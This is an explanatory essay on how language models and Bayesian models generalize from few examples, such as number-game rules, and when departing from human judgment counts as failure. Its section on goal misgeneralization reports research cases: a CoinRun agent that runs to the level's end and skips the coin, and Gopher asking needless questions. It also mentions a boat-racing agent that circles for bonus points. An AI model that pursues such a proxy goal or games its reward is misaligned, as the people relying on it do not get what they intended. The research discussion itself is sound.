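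Language models also sometimes avoid generalizing from one example in tasks that don't involve numbers. When GPT-4 had to judge whether a property of one kind of mammal extended to all mammals, its ratings did not correlate with people's. A chat version of GPT-3.5 gave a neutral or noncommittal reply to almost a quarter of such broad conclusions, much as GPT-3.5 sometimes answered that the next number was impossible to predict. Han and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models less likely to go beyond established facts. If so, some of the cautious answers in the number game may come from how developers train models to answer uncertain questions.

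## Models trained or built to generalize as people do

A model that rejects 32 after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 may never have generated the rule "powers of two". Or it may have generated the rule but given it a low prior, or failed to account for how strongly four powers of two support it. The answer is the same in each case, so tests of finished models rarely reveal the cause. Several research groups have therefore built or trained systems to match people. They can change one part of such a system at a time and see whether its answers become more or less like people's.

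### Rules in words, weighed by a formula

In 2023, Kevin Ellis built such a system for the number game and described it in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. It works in four steps.

1. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on source code, reads the example numbers and completes a sentence that begins "The number is". Repeating this up to 100 times gives a list of candidate rules in plain English.
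2. Codex turns each rule into a line of Python code. Running the code on the numbers from 1 to 100 gives the set that the rule covers.
3. The system calculates how probable the examples are under each rule. The formula applies the size principle but allows a small chance that an example came from the whole range.
4. The system multiplies this likelihood by a prior and averages over the rules, as in Tenenbaum's model.

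Ellis tried two priors. The first used the probability that a small language model assigns to the wording of a rule. For the second, Ellis represented the wording as 384 numbers and fitted a weight for each, so that the final predictions matched the average ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants. The fitted weights reflect which rules people find natural, although nobody has to state a rule.

With 50 to 100 proposed rules, the untuned prior fitted people's ratings fairly well and the tuned prior fitted them very closely. Tenenbaum's model needed more than 5,000 hypotheses. The fit was much worse when Codex proposed rules without seeing the examples or wrote them directly in Python instead of English.

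The close fit calls for some caution, because the tuned system has about 400 adjustable parameters and the original study produced only about 240 average ratings. Ellis always tested the system on ratings left out of the tuning, but he divided the ratings into ten parts and there were only eight example sets, so the system had usually learned from other ratings of the same set. The test therefore shows that the system can fill in missing ratings, which is easier than predicting people's answers to new examples.

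GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, matched people's judgments much less well on its own. Ellis gave it the same introduction and examples, asked whether each test number belonged, and used the share of yes answers in ten runs. He also fitted a curve to convert these shares into ratings, so that overconfidence alone would not count against GPT-4. Its judgments were still "decidedly different from humans". Ellis adds that this doesn't make them wrong, because there is no true answer to whether 30 belongs with 60.

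#### Which part made the difference?

Codex proposed the rules for Ellis's system in the number game, so comparing that system with GPT-4 can't show whether GPT-4 proposed the wrong rules or weighed them badly. His second experiment is more informative because GPT-4 both proposed the system's rules and answered on its own. The experiment used data from Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman's study of 112 logical concepts, in which 1,596 people learned the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". They saw up to five colored shapes at a time, chose the ones they thought were wudsy, and then learned the right answer. The meaning could be as simple as "blue" or depend on the other shapes, as in "the largest blue object".

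With 100 proposals for each group of shapes, the system accounted for 81 percent of the variation in people's answers, much more than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 could therefore produce suitable rules when asked for them, but when asked only for an answer, it did not use them as people do. Similarly, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that GPT-4o narrowed its answers only after a prompt listed the properties of the numbers. However, part of the system's advantage came from its prior and noise settings, which Ellis fitted to human answers. GPT-4 alone had no such settings.

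Tuning the prior mattered more here than in the number game, perhaps because people can phrase a logical rule in many ways and the untuned prior depended too much on the phrasing. The system was slightly less accurate than people. When Ellis tuned it for accuracy instead, it became slightly more accurate than people but matched their answers less well.

He also tested two new concepts on 16 people, using the prior from the older data. The system correctly predicted that people would learn "shapes with the majority color" after two groups of shapes. It predicted that they would need four groups to learn "shapes with the least common color", but they needed three. This is better evidence of generalization than the number-game test, though it covers only two concepts.

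These comparisons are now history. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and they don't show how current models would do alone.

### A small pool of rules

Ellis's system for the number game processes all the examples together, so it can't reproduce the effect of their order. In September 2026, Piriyakulkij and colleagues, including Ellis and Tenenbaum, described a successor that keeps a small pool of rules and updates it as examples arrive. Each rule has an English description and a Python program. After a new example, GPT-4 generates revisions, and the system recalculates how well each rule fits everything seen so far. It then drops improbable rules and copies probable ones.

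The prior for number concepts needs no tuning, since each extra word in a rule's description divides the rule's prior by e, or about 2.7. "Powers of two except 32" has two more words than "powers of two", so its prior is about 7 times lower. The likelihood, as the paper states it, doesn't depend on how many numbers a rule covers, so any preference for narrow rules must come mainly from the rules GPT-4 suggests.

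The team also tested the system on 250 list functions. People see how a hidden program changes one list of numbers into another, then predict what it will do to the next list. With five proposals, the system predicted which programs people found easy far better than an earlier specialized model did with 500,000 proposals. A version that processed all the examples at once fitted the human results less well. For 100 of the programs, the team compared how accuracy changed from one example to the next. The sequential system matched people best on 70 of them.

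#### When a better player is a worse match

In the game Zendo, players build scenes from colored blocks and learn whether each scene follows a hidden rule. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, gives the most detailed results. Each player saw one scene that followed the rule, built seven scenes of their own, and then judged eight test scenes. The language models received the scenes as text. In the table, R² measures how well each version predicted people's accuracy across ten rules, separately for scenes that followed the rule and scenes that didn't.

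| Player | Correct out of 8 | R² with people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | |
| Language model alone | 4.60 | 0.25 |
| Pool of strict rules | 6.55 | 0.10 |
| Pool of fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 0.57 |
| Fuzzy rules, all scenes processed at once | 4.57 | 0.05 |

A strict rule has no exceptions, while a fuzzy rule holds only most of the time. The pool of strict rules played better than people and matched them poorly. With fuzzy rules, it did about as well as people and did worse on the same rules and scenes that people found harder. The paper suggests that people may look for fuzzy rules because few everyday regularities are exact. Carelessness could also explain the result, since either one would make people's answers less consistent with any exact rule.

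One setting also builds part of the match with people into the system. In the 2026 version, a scene that fits a fuzzy rule typically has a 70 percent chance of a yes, and one that doesn't fit has a 90 percent chance of a no. The system will therefore tend to be more accurate on scenes that break the rule, as people are.

In both papers, as the system considered more rules, its match to people in Zendo first improved and then worsened. The researchers see this as a sign of *bounded rationality*, the idea that people reason sensibly within limited time and memory. The result fits that idea, but the number of rules the system considers is also a setting that researchers can adjust until its answers match people's, so we can't infer from the best-fitting number how many rules a person considers.

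The 2024 paper also found that the language model chose tests poorly, doing worse than random selection. With strict rules, the system judged 6.55 scenes correctly when a formula selected the most informative scene to build, 5.84 when it built scenes at random, and 4.72 when the language model chose. Models also chose poor tests in the 2-4-6 task and the button game.

### A Bayesian model trained on human answers

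In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) turned Tenenbaum's Bayesian model into a neural network rather than adding calculations to a language model. The 30-million-parameter network was not trained on ordinary text, so it is not a language model.

Training took two stages. The researchers first generated 100,000 practice games by drawing a rule from the Bayesian prior, drawing examples from the rule and asking about other numbers. The network learned from these games to predict the answers without listing or weighing any hypotheses. On new example sets, its predictions correlated at 0.997 with those of the Bayesian model.

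They then trained it further on people's answers to 178 of the 255 sets in Bigelow and Piantadosi's dataset. The next table gives results for 51 sets outside the network's training data. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual shares of people who said yes.

| Model | Correlation with people | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Tenenbaum's Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
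| Bayesian model with a fitted prior | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model with fitted prior and likelihoods | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network trained only on practice games | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network trained only on human answers | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network trained on both | 0.81 | 0.153 |

Both stages were necessary for the best result. Even a perfect model would have some error, because only about 11 people judged each number.

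The most surprising result is that predictions for new sets hardly improved when Lake and colleagues gave each of the 5,084 hypotheses its own adjustable prior (the fitted-prior row). Bowers and Davis warned that a free choice of prior lets a Bayesian model fit almost any result, but here it helped little. The fit improved much more when the likelihoods could change too, which lets a rule remain possible after an example that doesn't fit it. In this dataset, people therefore probably differ from Tenenbaum's model mainly in how they count examples for or against a rule, and less in which rules they find plausible beforehand.

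Given the examples 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigns "multiples of six" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. The size principle explains the gap because it favors the smaller set. There are 16 multiples of six and 50 even numbers, so two examples favor "multiples of six" by a factor of (50/16)^2, or about 10. People seem to have mostly missed "multiples of six" or found it less convincing. The trained network's answers were closest to "even numbers", with a weight of 0.46.

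Given the examples 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model assigns nearly all its probability to "multiples of eight", but people's answers also fitted "even numbers" and "ends in 8". People also accepted numbers in the 80s, which the trained network failed to predict. Since 80 doesn't end in 8, some people seem to accept numbers that resemble only some of the examples, which a model can't reproduce if it discards any rule that even one example contradicts.

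The preference for simple, broad rules may help explain why Bazigaran and Sohn's standard Bayesian model fitted this dataset slightly better without the size principle. But the answers can't show whether people missed that 66 and 78 are multiples of six, or noticed but still preferred "even numbers". Asking participants to list every rule they considered would help distinguish these possibilities.

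Lake and colleagues found the same shift towards simpler rules in two other tasks, including the one with the word "wudsy". In the other, people sorted objects into two categories. A network trained on answers from one study predicted those in a study published six years later almost as well as a network trained on the later one. The shift therefore doesn't depend on arithmetic, although the researchers measured it against a particular Bayesian model in each task.

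### Teaching language models to be Bayesian

Training can also change how a language model uses examples. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes experiments at Google in which a model recommends flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights, then learns which one the user wanted. The user might care about price, duration, departure time or number of stops, and the model has to work out these preferences from the user's choices.

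An ideal Bayesian assistant picked the right flight 81 percent of the time by the last round. Untrained language models did much worse, and many stopped improving after the first round. People improved more than most of the models as they saw more choices but did not match the Bayesian assistant.

The researchers then trained versions of two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen. Some versions learned from an assistant that knew the user's preferences and always picked correctly. Others learned from the Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. Learning from the Bayesian assistant worked better. Models trained this way made the same choice as that assistant about 80 percent of the time, and the benefit carried over to hotels and online shopping.

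Imitating the Bayesian guesses helps even though some are wrong, probably because they depend only on what the user has already chosen, whereas the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the model can't yet know. In the number game, an assistant that knew the rule was "powers of two" would accept 32 and reject 20 after seeing only 16, and a model trained on such answers would learn to be certain without reason.

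The goal of this training is ideal reasoning, which differs from human reasoning. In the number game, for example, Lake and colleagues' network imitated Tenenbaum's Bayesian model almost perfectly, but before it learned from human answers, its answers had a correlation of only 0.65 with people's. A language model trained to imitate the same Bayesian model would probably face a similar limit.

### Similar answers from different processes

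Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested whether language models can match people without a Bayesian model to guide them. They used the "wudsy" task, with each shape written out as text, such as "medium blue rectangle", and tested both off-the-shelf models and models whose weights they tuned. Across four experiments, language models fitted human behavior at least as well as the Bayesian models that had previously done best. Ellis had found a much poorer match for GPT-4 alone, and tuning may account for some of the difference.

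Unlike language models, the Bayesian models have logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not" built in. The two kinds of model also made different predictions about which rules people infer. Loo and colleagues conclude that the language models are probably not just doing the Bayesian calculation in another form and may offer a new theory of how people form logical concepts.

If two models match people equally well but rely on different rules, at least one of them must work differently from people. Researchers can't tell which from the fit alone, so they would need items on which the two models give different answers.

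A model trained on human answers may also succeed through a shortcut. Lake and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that other researchers tuned on data from many psychology experiments. Its prompts include a participant's earlier responses, and critics argue that it learned to rely on patterns in these responses instead of on the tasks themselves. Someone who has said yes nine times in a row may well say yes again, so a model could predict the tenth answer without using the examples.

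Lake and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by giving their network the correct answers to earlier questions rather than participants' answers. Even so, its mistakes only partly match people's. In one task, participants learned invented words that stood for colors or for ways of arranging them, and then translated new phrases into rows of colored circles. A common mistake was to translate each word as one color, even words that stood for an arrangement. This accounted for 24 percent of people's errors. It accounted for 10 percent of the network's errors before the network was trained on human answers and 44 percent afterwards, so the training overshot the human share.

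Experiments that change the conditions provide better evidence about the process people use. When people memorized three extra numbers during the number game, they held on to their early guesses more strongly. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced this by shrinking their system's pool from 70 rules to 20, which supports the idea that people consider fewer alternatives when their memory is occupied. But the earlier model by Thaker and colleagues reproduced the effect by going from 130 to 70, so a pool of 70 represents an undistracted person in one model and a distracted person in the other. The pool sizes therefore can't be taken as estimates of how many rules people keep in mind. A stricter test would set the pool sizes using one experiment and use them to predict the effect of distraction in another.

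## When a departure from human judgment counts as a failure

Researchers who model human generalization treat every departure from people's answers as an error to reduce. Someone who gives a language model a few examples to get a job done may not care whether other people would answer the same way. Holding a language model to a human standard therefore needs an argument, and one such argument has four premises.

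1. A choice is an error only against some standard.
2. Ambiguous examples don't supply a standard, because they fit several rules that disagree about new cases.
3. When a person gives examples to get something done, the standard is what that person meant.
4. What most people infer from the examples is evidence of what the person meant.

If all four are true, a departure from a clear human consensus counts against a model. It doesn't prove the model is wrong, because the person may have meant something few readers would guess.

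Millière and Rathkopf describe anthropocentric bias as, roughly, judging language models by human standards without adequate justification. The four premises are meant to provide that justification, but most have exceptions.

### Standards that don't depend on people

An error needs a standard, but that standard can be the model's own stated rule. A model that names "powers of two" as the rule and then accepts 20 has made a mistake, regardless of which rule the examples were meant to show. This check only catches inconsistency, so a model that names "even numbers" and accepts 20 passes.

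Bayes' rule can provide a stricter standard. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to choose between "powers of two" and "even numbers", draws four members of the chosen set at random, and gets 16, 8, 2 and 64. The probability that 20 belongs to the chosen set is then about 0.0004. A model that is told the procedure and puts the probability at 0.5 is mistaken, even if everyone in the human baseline gives the same answer.

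People who write prompts don't choose their rules by tossing a coin, so the prior has to come from another source. That source matters little after the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64. A learner would still favor "even numbers" only if that rule had seemed thousands of times as plausible as "powers of two" at the start. If the examples are random, a model that ignores four of them therefore fails the Bayesian standard under almost any sensible prior. After a single example, where people and o1-mini differed most, the right answer by that standard depends much more on the prior.

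The priors that researchers use for the number game also come largely from people. Tenenbaum based his list of hypotheses on people's similarity judgments, and in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis tuned one of his priors to people's ratings. So a model that departs from a Bayesian calculation with such a prior still departs, less directly, from a human standard.

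### Goodman's riddle

A preference for simple rules can't easily provide a prior without help from people, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things first examined before a certain date, say the start of 2030, if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first rule predicts that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, learning by induction therefore requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which we can extend to new cases, from non-projectible ones.

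"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. But suppose some people grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to things first examined before 2030 if they are blue and to all others if they are green. These people would have to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if first examined before 2030, otherwise bleen".

This affects any prior based on the length of a description, because even an objective formula depends on a choice of language that is not objective. In the system that Piriyakulkij and colleagues built for number concepts, each extra word divides a rule's prior by about 2.7. In English, "green" has one word and "green if examined before 2030, otherwise blue" has seven, so this kind of prior would favor green by about 400 to 1. In the other language, it would favor grue by the same amount.

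Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers whether the flaw in "grue" lies in its reference to a time, its definition, or the unnaturalness of the property. If some properties mark real divisions in the world and others don't, naturalness would give a standard independent of people. But it would help little where people and language models choose differently. Ruling out unnatural properties doesn't decide between "powers of two" and "even numbers", for example, because both are natural.

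Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not, because people have often made predictions using "green" but not "grue". On this view the right prior comes from human practice, which supports the claim that ambiguous examples don't set a standard by themselves. But a history of use explains why people prefer "green" better than it explains why predictions that use it should come true.

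The same problem arose in the grid puzzles, where Claude Sonnet 4's rule about sorted color codes looks bizarre in a picture but simple in a table of digits. Whether a rule counted as simple depended on the form of the input, much as whether "green" or "grue" counts as simpler depends on the language used to define them.

### Whether the person's meaning settles the matter

Using what the person meant as the standard assumes that there is a fact about what they meant. The philosopher Saul Kripke questioned this assumption in his 1982 reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein on rules. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both "plus" and "quus". She can't settle the question by recalling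 a rule such as "count both piles together", because the skeptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

Under Kripke's proposed solution, we say that someone means addition if their answers agree with those of the community, and no further fact about the individual makes this true. If he is right, human agreement is part of what makes an answer correct, not just evidence of the standard. This would strengthen the case for a human standard, but many philosophers reject the solution, and the argument for a human standard doesn't need it.

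Kripke's problem also differs from the one in the number game, where people all agree that 32 is a power of two and that 20 is even, but are unsure which of these familiar rules the examples illustrate. They can usually find out simply by asking whoever wrote the examples. Someone who meant powers of two will say without hesitation that 20 doesn't fit.

In everyday work, though, a person may have no answer ready. In the earlier example, a developer shows a model three urgent customer messages, all about failed payments. The developer might immediately say that a polite report of a possible data leak is also urgent. But they might have to think about a message from a customer who threatens to cancel unless the company changes its logo, and could reasonably decide either way. Until they decide, the model can't get their intention for that message wrong, because they don't have a settled one.

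#### When the facts decide

In science, what the person had in mind may not matter. If a chemist lists four molecules that bind to a protein and asks which others will, they want an answer that an experiment would confirm. We could still use what the chemist meant as the standard, but they meant "whatever really binds". Most people's inferences are weak evidence of that, because the question is about molecules rather than the chemist.

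In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses image recognition to argue that a departure from human judgment may be an insight. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on pictures with the tiny changes that fool networks but not people, and these networks still classified ordinary pictures well. When the researchers removed the features that made networks vulnerable to these changes, the networks also got worse at classifying ordinary pictures. The features therefore seem to carry real information, which people may miss because their perception is less acute. Buckner also suggests that AlphaFold, a network that outperformed specialists at predicting how proteins fold, may use patterns people can't see.

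A network that departs from human judgment can be right, but we need an independent reason to think it is, such as a successful prediction. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was no more accurate than people on the experiments with known answers, which gives little reason to assume that a network has better insight than people in everyday reasoning.

### How good the consensus is as evidence

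People's inferences are evidence of what a writer meant mainly because the writer is a person too. A careful writer can predict a conclusion that nearly all readers would draw. For example, someone who means even numbers and rereads 16, 8, 2 and 64 will probably notice that they look like powers of two and add a number such as 20.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* provides some support for this. Tuning the system's prior to human judgments also improved its average accuracy at learning concepts, as we would expect if the people who design concepts and the people who learn them find similar rules natural. The benefit might not extend to rules that come from nature.

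A departure from human judgment is weaker evidence of failure when people disagree, but even strong agreement can mislead. Suppose a user writes the dates 03/04/2026 and 05/06/2026 and asks a model to write 07/08/2026 in words. Most Americans would read the last date as July 8 and most British people as 7 August. A baseline collected in one country would show a clear consensus that misleads anyone building a tool for the other. A larger sample from the same country would make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

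A majority of readers can also infer the wrong rule, as most of Wason's participants did at first in the 2-4-6 task, because he had not picked the triple as a typical example of his rule. Consensus is good evidence of the intended rule only if writers choose their examples roughly as readers assume they do.

Researchers could test this directly by asking people to write examples for a task of their own, recording the rule each person had in mind, and counting how often most readers recover it. The large number-game dataset doesn't let us measure this, because nobody was trying to communicate anything with its example sets.

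### Whether choosing another rule is goal misgeneralization

AI safety researchers call a similar problem *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. In the video game CoinRun, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often skipped the coin. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" fit the training levels equally well. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

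In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the definition to any learning system, including a language model that learns from a prompt. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the sample answers asked the user for both values before giving the result. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but for 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The examples fitted both "ask for any unknown values" and "ask at least one question first", but the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all variables are known, which ruled out the second rule.

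Suppose a person means powers of two, but a model shown 16, 8, 2 and 64 accepts all even numbers. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this would count as goal misgeneralization if it meets several conditions.

| Condition | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Its behavior fits the examples | Yes, since all four numbers are even |
| Its behavior on new cases follows some coherent goal | Yes, if it accepts even numbers consistently |
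| It is able to follow the intended rule | Yes, if it can identify powers of two |
| Its behavior doesn't fit the intended rule | Yes, because this person meant powers of two |

The condition about ability excludes some failures in the number game. Llama-3-8B could not reliably identify squares or cubes, so its failure to follow the rule "squares" would be a lack of ability. GPT-4o could identify the relevant properties, so it is a better candidate. The definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue one, so it can apply to a task as simple as sorting numbers.

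The last condition, however, depends on what the person meant. If they had meant even numbers, the same answers would be a success. We therefore can't use the definition to decide whether an ambiguous prompt has produced an error, because the definition requires an intended rule.

In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way, the agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines", since nothing in the training favored shape over color. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward still went with the coin after it had moved. A prompt that contains only ambiguous examples is like the maze experiment, because the examples don't favor one possible rule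 over another.

#### The writer's fault or the model's

Another question is who should fix the problem. *Goal misspecification* means that the objective used to train an AI system doesn't capture what people want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that this often happens because the objective leaves too much open. For Shah and colleagues, by contrast, a specification problem involves incorrect feedback, while goal misgeneralization can result from feedback that is correct but leaves several goals possible.

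Someone thinking of even numbers might give the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, which are all even but are also all powers of two. If a model then infers the wrong rule, the fault could lie with the prompt or the model, and a human baseline can help determine which. If nearly all readers recover the intended rule and the model doesn't, the examples were probably good enough and the model needs improvement. If hardly any readers recover it, the writer should add an example, since no model could reasonably have done better.

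### Buckner's warning and its limits

Researchers sometimes hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Buckner calls this bias *anthropofabulation*, which means defining an ability by how humans do it and exaggerating how well they do it. Psychologists comparing chimpanzees with children sometimes tested the children on a caregiver's lap and the chimpanzees with strangers behind plexiglass, then treated the difference in scores as a difference in ability.

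He finds the same bias in complaints that neural networks exploit flaws in their rewards instead of learning the real task. One network, trained to play a boat-racing game, kept circling to collect bonus points and never finished the race. Similarly, players of the game *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player because each one earned a few points. We blame the game's design for this rather than concluding that the players lack real intelligence.

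Buckner wrote about networks that recognize images and play games. He deliberately left language aside, though he expects the same biases there. His warning applies to ambiguous examples in at least two ways. It is wrong to compare a model with an idealized person who always finds the narrowest rule, since actual people overlook "multiples of six" after 66 and 78 and say yes to stray numbers. It is also misleading to say that a person needs four examples and a model needs billions of words, because people bring years of experience with numbers to those four examples.

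The warning applies most strongly to claims that a model isn't really reasoning. If people make the same mistake, it can't show that the model lacks an ability people have. But the mistake may still be unacceptable. Suppose most readers of the developer's three messages would conclude that "urgent" means "about a failed payment". A model that draws the same conclusion will ignore a report of a data leak, and the damage is the same even if a new employee would have ignored it too.

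An error that people and models share can do more harm when a model makes it. Suppose 60 percent of people would misread the examples, and five people check each message independently. All five would miss the leak about 8 percent of the time. Five runs of one model may all miss it, because repeated runs vary much less than people do. Comparison with the human baseline would correctly show that the model agrees with most people, but that would be of little use to the company.

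### Four cases

Buckner points out that comparisons between people and machines serve different purposes, such as modelling human psychology and finding alternatives to human labor. The same result can be a success for one purpose and a failure for another.

| Result | For a model of human generalization | For the person who gave the examples |
|---|---|---|
| People agree and the model departs | Failure | Probably a failure |
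| People are split | Failure if the model's answers don't show the split | Either choice is defensible, but hiding the doubt may not be |
| People and the model share an error | Success | Failure |
| The model is right by an unintended rule | Right answer, possibly by a different process | Success until the two rules disagree |

#### People agree and the model departs

If nearly everyone rejects 20 after seeing the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, but a model accepts it, it is reasonable to treat the model's answer as a mistake unless its defenders can show otherwise. They could show that this user meant something else, that the baseline comes from the wrong population, that an independent fact supports the model's answer, or that the answer format rather than the choice of rule caused the result.

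An apparent human consensus is sometimes weaker evidence that a language model has failed. Most people rejected 41 after the examples 15, 39 and 35, but Tenenbaum's model accepts it with a probability of 0.80. The human majority is still some evidence of what a writer would mean, but there is a reasonable argument for accepting 41.

#### The model is right by an unintended rule

Millière and Rathkopf warn against assuming that a model with an unintended rule got the right answer by luck. They call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to dismiss a model's strategy as incompetent just because it differs from the human one. A model can add if it uses a general method, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it only looks up memorized sums, because then it has no way to handle a new sum.

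Whether a model's unintended rule matters therefore depends on where it disagrees with the intended one. "Factors of 64" and "powers of two" cover exactly the same numbers from 1 to 100, so they are a single hypothesis in the number game, and a model that uses "factors of 64" when the person meant "powers of two" will never give a wrong answer. If someone later extends the range, the model will reject 128, which matters only if the person will ever need numbers above 100.

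Testing more cases helps, but an unintended rule can still pass quite a few tests. If it disagrees with the intended rule on one case in ten, it will pass ten randomly chosen tests about 35 percent of the time. It is better to choose cases where a suspected alternative rule and the intended rule give different answers.

A model that gets such cases wrong may still have the right rule and fail to carry it out. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about puzzles in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and must change another string in the same way. Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a rearranged alphabet, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting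 positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool.

Asking for the rule directly is informative, as it was with the grid puzzles, but the rules people state deserve as much suspicion as the rules models state. Buckner describes experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people choose one option and the experimenter secretly hands them another. Most people readily explain why they chose the option they had turned down. Someone who solves a puzzle at a glance may likewise write down a tidy rule afterwards that played no part in the solution. People's stated rules may therefore match the intended rules more closely than the process they used to solve the puzzles did.

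### When people are split

If half of a representative group accepts a number and half rejects it, neither answer is a clear mistake. A model can still be at fault for presenting its answer as certain, or for acting on it when it could have asked for clarification.

Test conditions often make it impossible to see whether a model is uncertain. Buckner notes that people can usually say that a picture is strange or ambiguous, but image networks had no such option. In the number game, counting GPT-3.5's reply "impossible to predict" as a no similarly treated an expression of doubt as a rejection.

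#### When to ask

Asking also has a downside. Suppose a wrong answer does harm C, a question imposes a burden q, and the model's preferred answer is right with probability p. If the person's reply settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × C is greater than q. In the example with four equally plausible rules, the probability that 20 belongs is 0.51 when 16 is the only example, so the model should ask whenever an error is more than about twice as bad as a question. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, it is almost certain that 20 doesn't belong, so asking is worthwhile only if an error is about 2,600 times as bad as a question. An error may be that bad when an agent is about to delete files, but rarely when it sorts a list.

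Gopher's question "What's 6?" shows the opposite failure. All ten examples in its prompt included questions, so asking was part of the pattern it continued. A tendency to ask is useful only if it depends on real doubt about what the person wants.

Shah and colleagues suggest detecting such doubt by keeping all the functions that fit the training data and deferring to people where those functions disagree. They warn that requiring every function to agree can be too cautious. For example, on Tenenbaum's list of hypotheses for the number game, the ones that still fit after 16, 8, 2 and 64 are "powers of two", "even numbers" and 74 long intervals. All of them include 4 and 32, but they disagree about each of the other 94 numbers not yet shown. A model that required unanimity would ask about all 94, although people have almost no doubt about them.

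Hypothesis averaging avoids this because it gives the long intervals and "even numbers" almost no weight. If the model asked only when the probability of belonging was between 0.1 and 0.9, it would ask about none of the 94. But Shah and colleagues note that averaging depends heavily on the chosen prior, so there is still the problem of whose prior to use. A model with an unusual prior may be confident in cases where it should ask.

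They also give an imaginary example of a good question. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI assistant learned to schedule Alice's meetings with friends, which always took place in restaurants. The rules "book a restaurant" and "book whatever Alice prefers" fitted all her past requests equally well. When she asks for a meeting during the pandemic, the ideal assistant asks whether she wants to meet in person or online. Alice can answer this easily, and it addresses the one point on which the two rules now disagree.

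People are not necessarily a good standard for when to ask for clarification. If two halves of a group are each sure of a different rule, no individual would think to ask, but a tool that serves the whole group should. For example, an American may read 07/08/2026 as July 8 and a British reader may read it as August 7, without either seeing any ambiguity. A model that has read text from both countries could notice the problem and ask which format the user means.

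Repeated runs of a model rarely reveal such splits, but the model's estimate of how a group of people would answer may reveal them. Wu and colleagues used this kind of estimate to measure divergence. A developer could request the estimate first and, whenever it shows serious disagreement, have the model ask the user who gave the examples to choose the rule.
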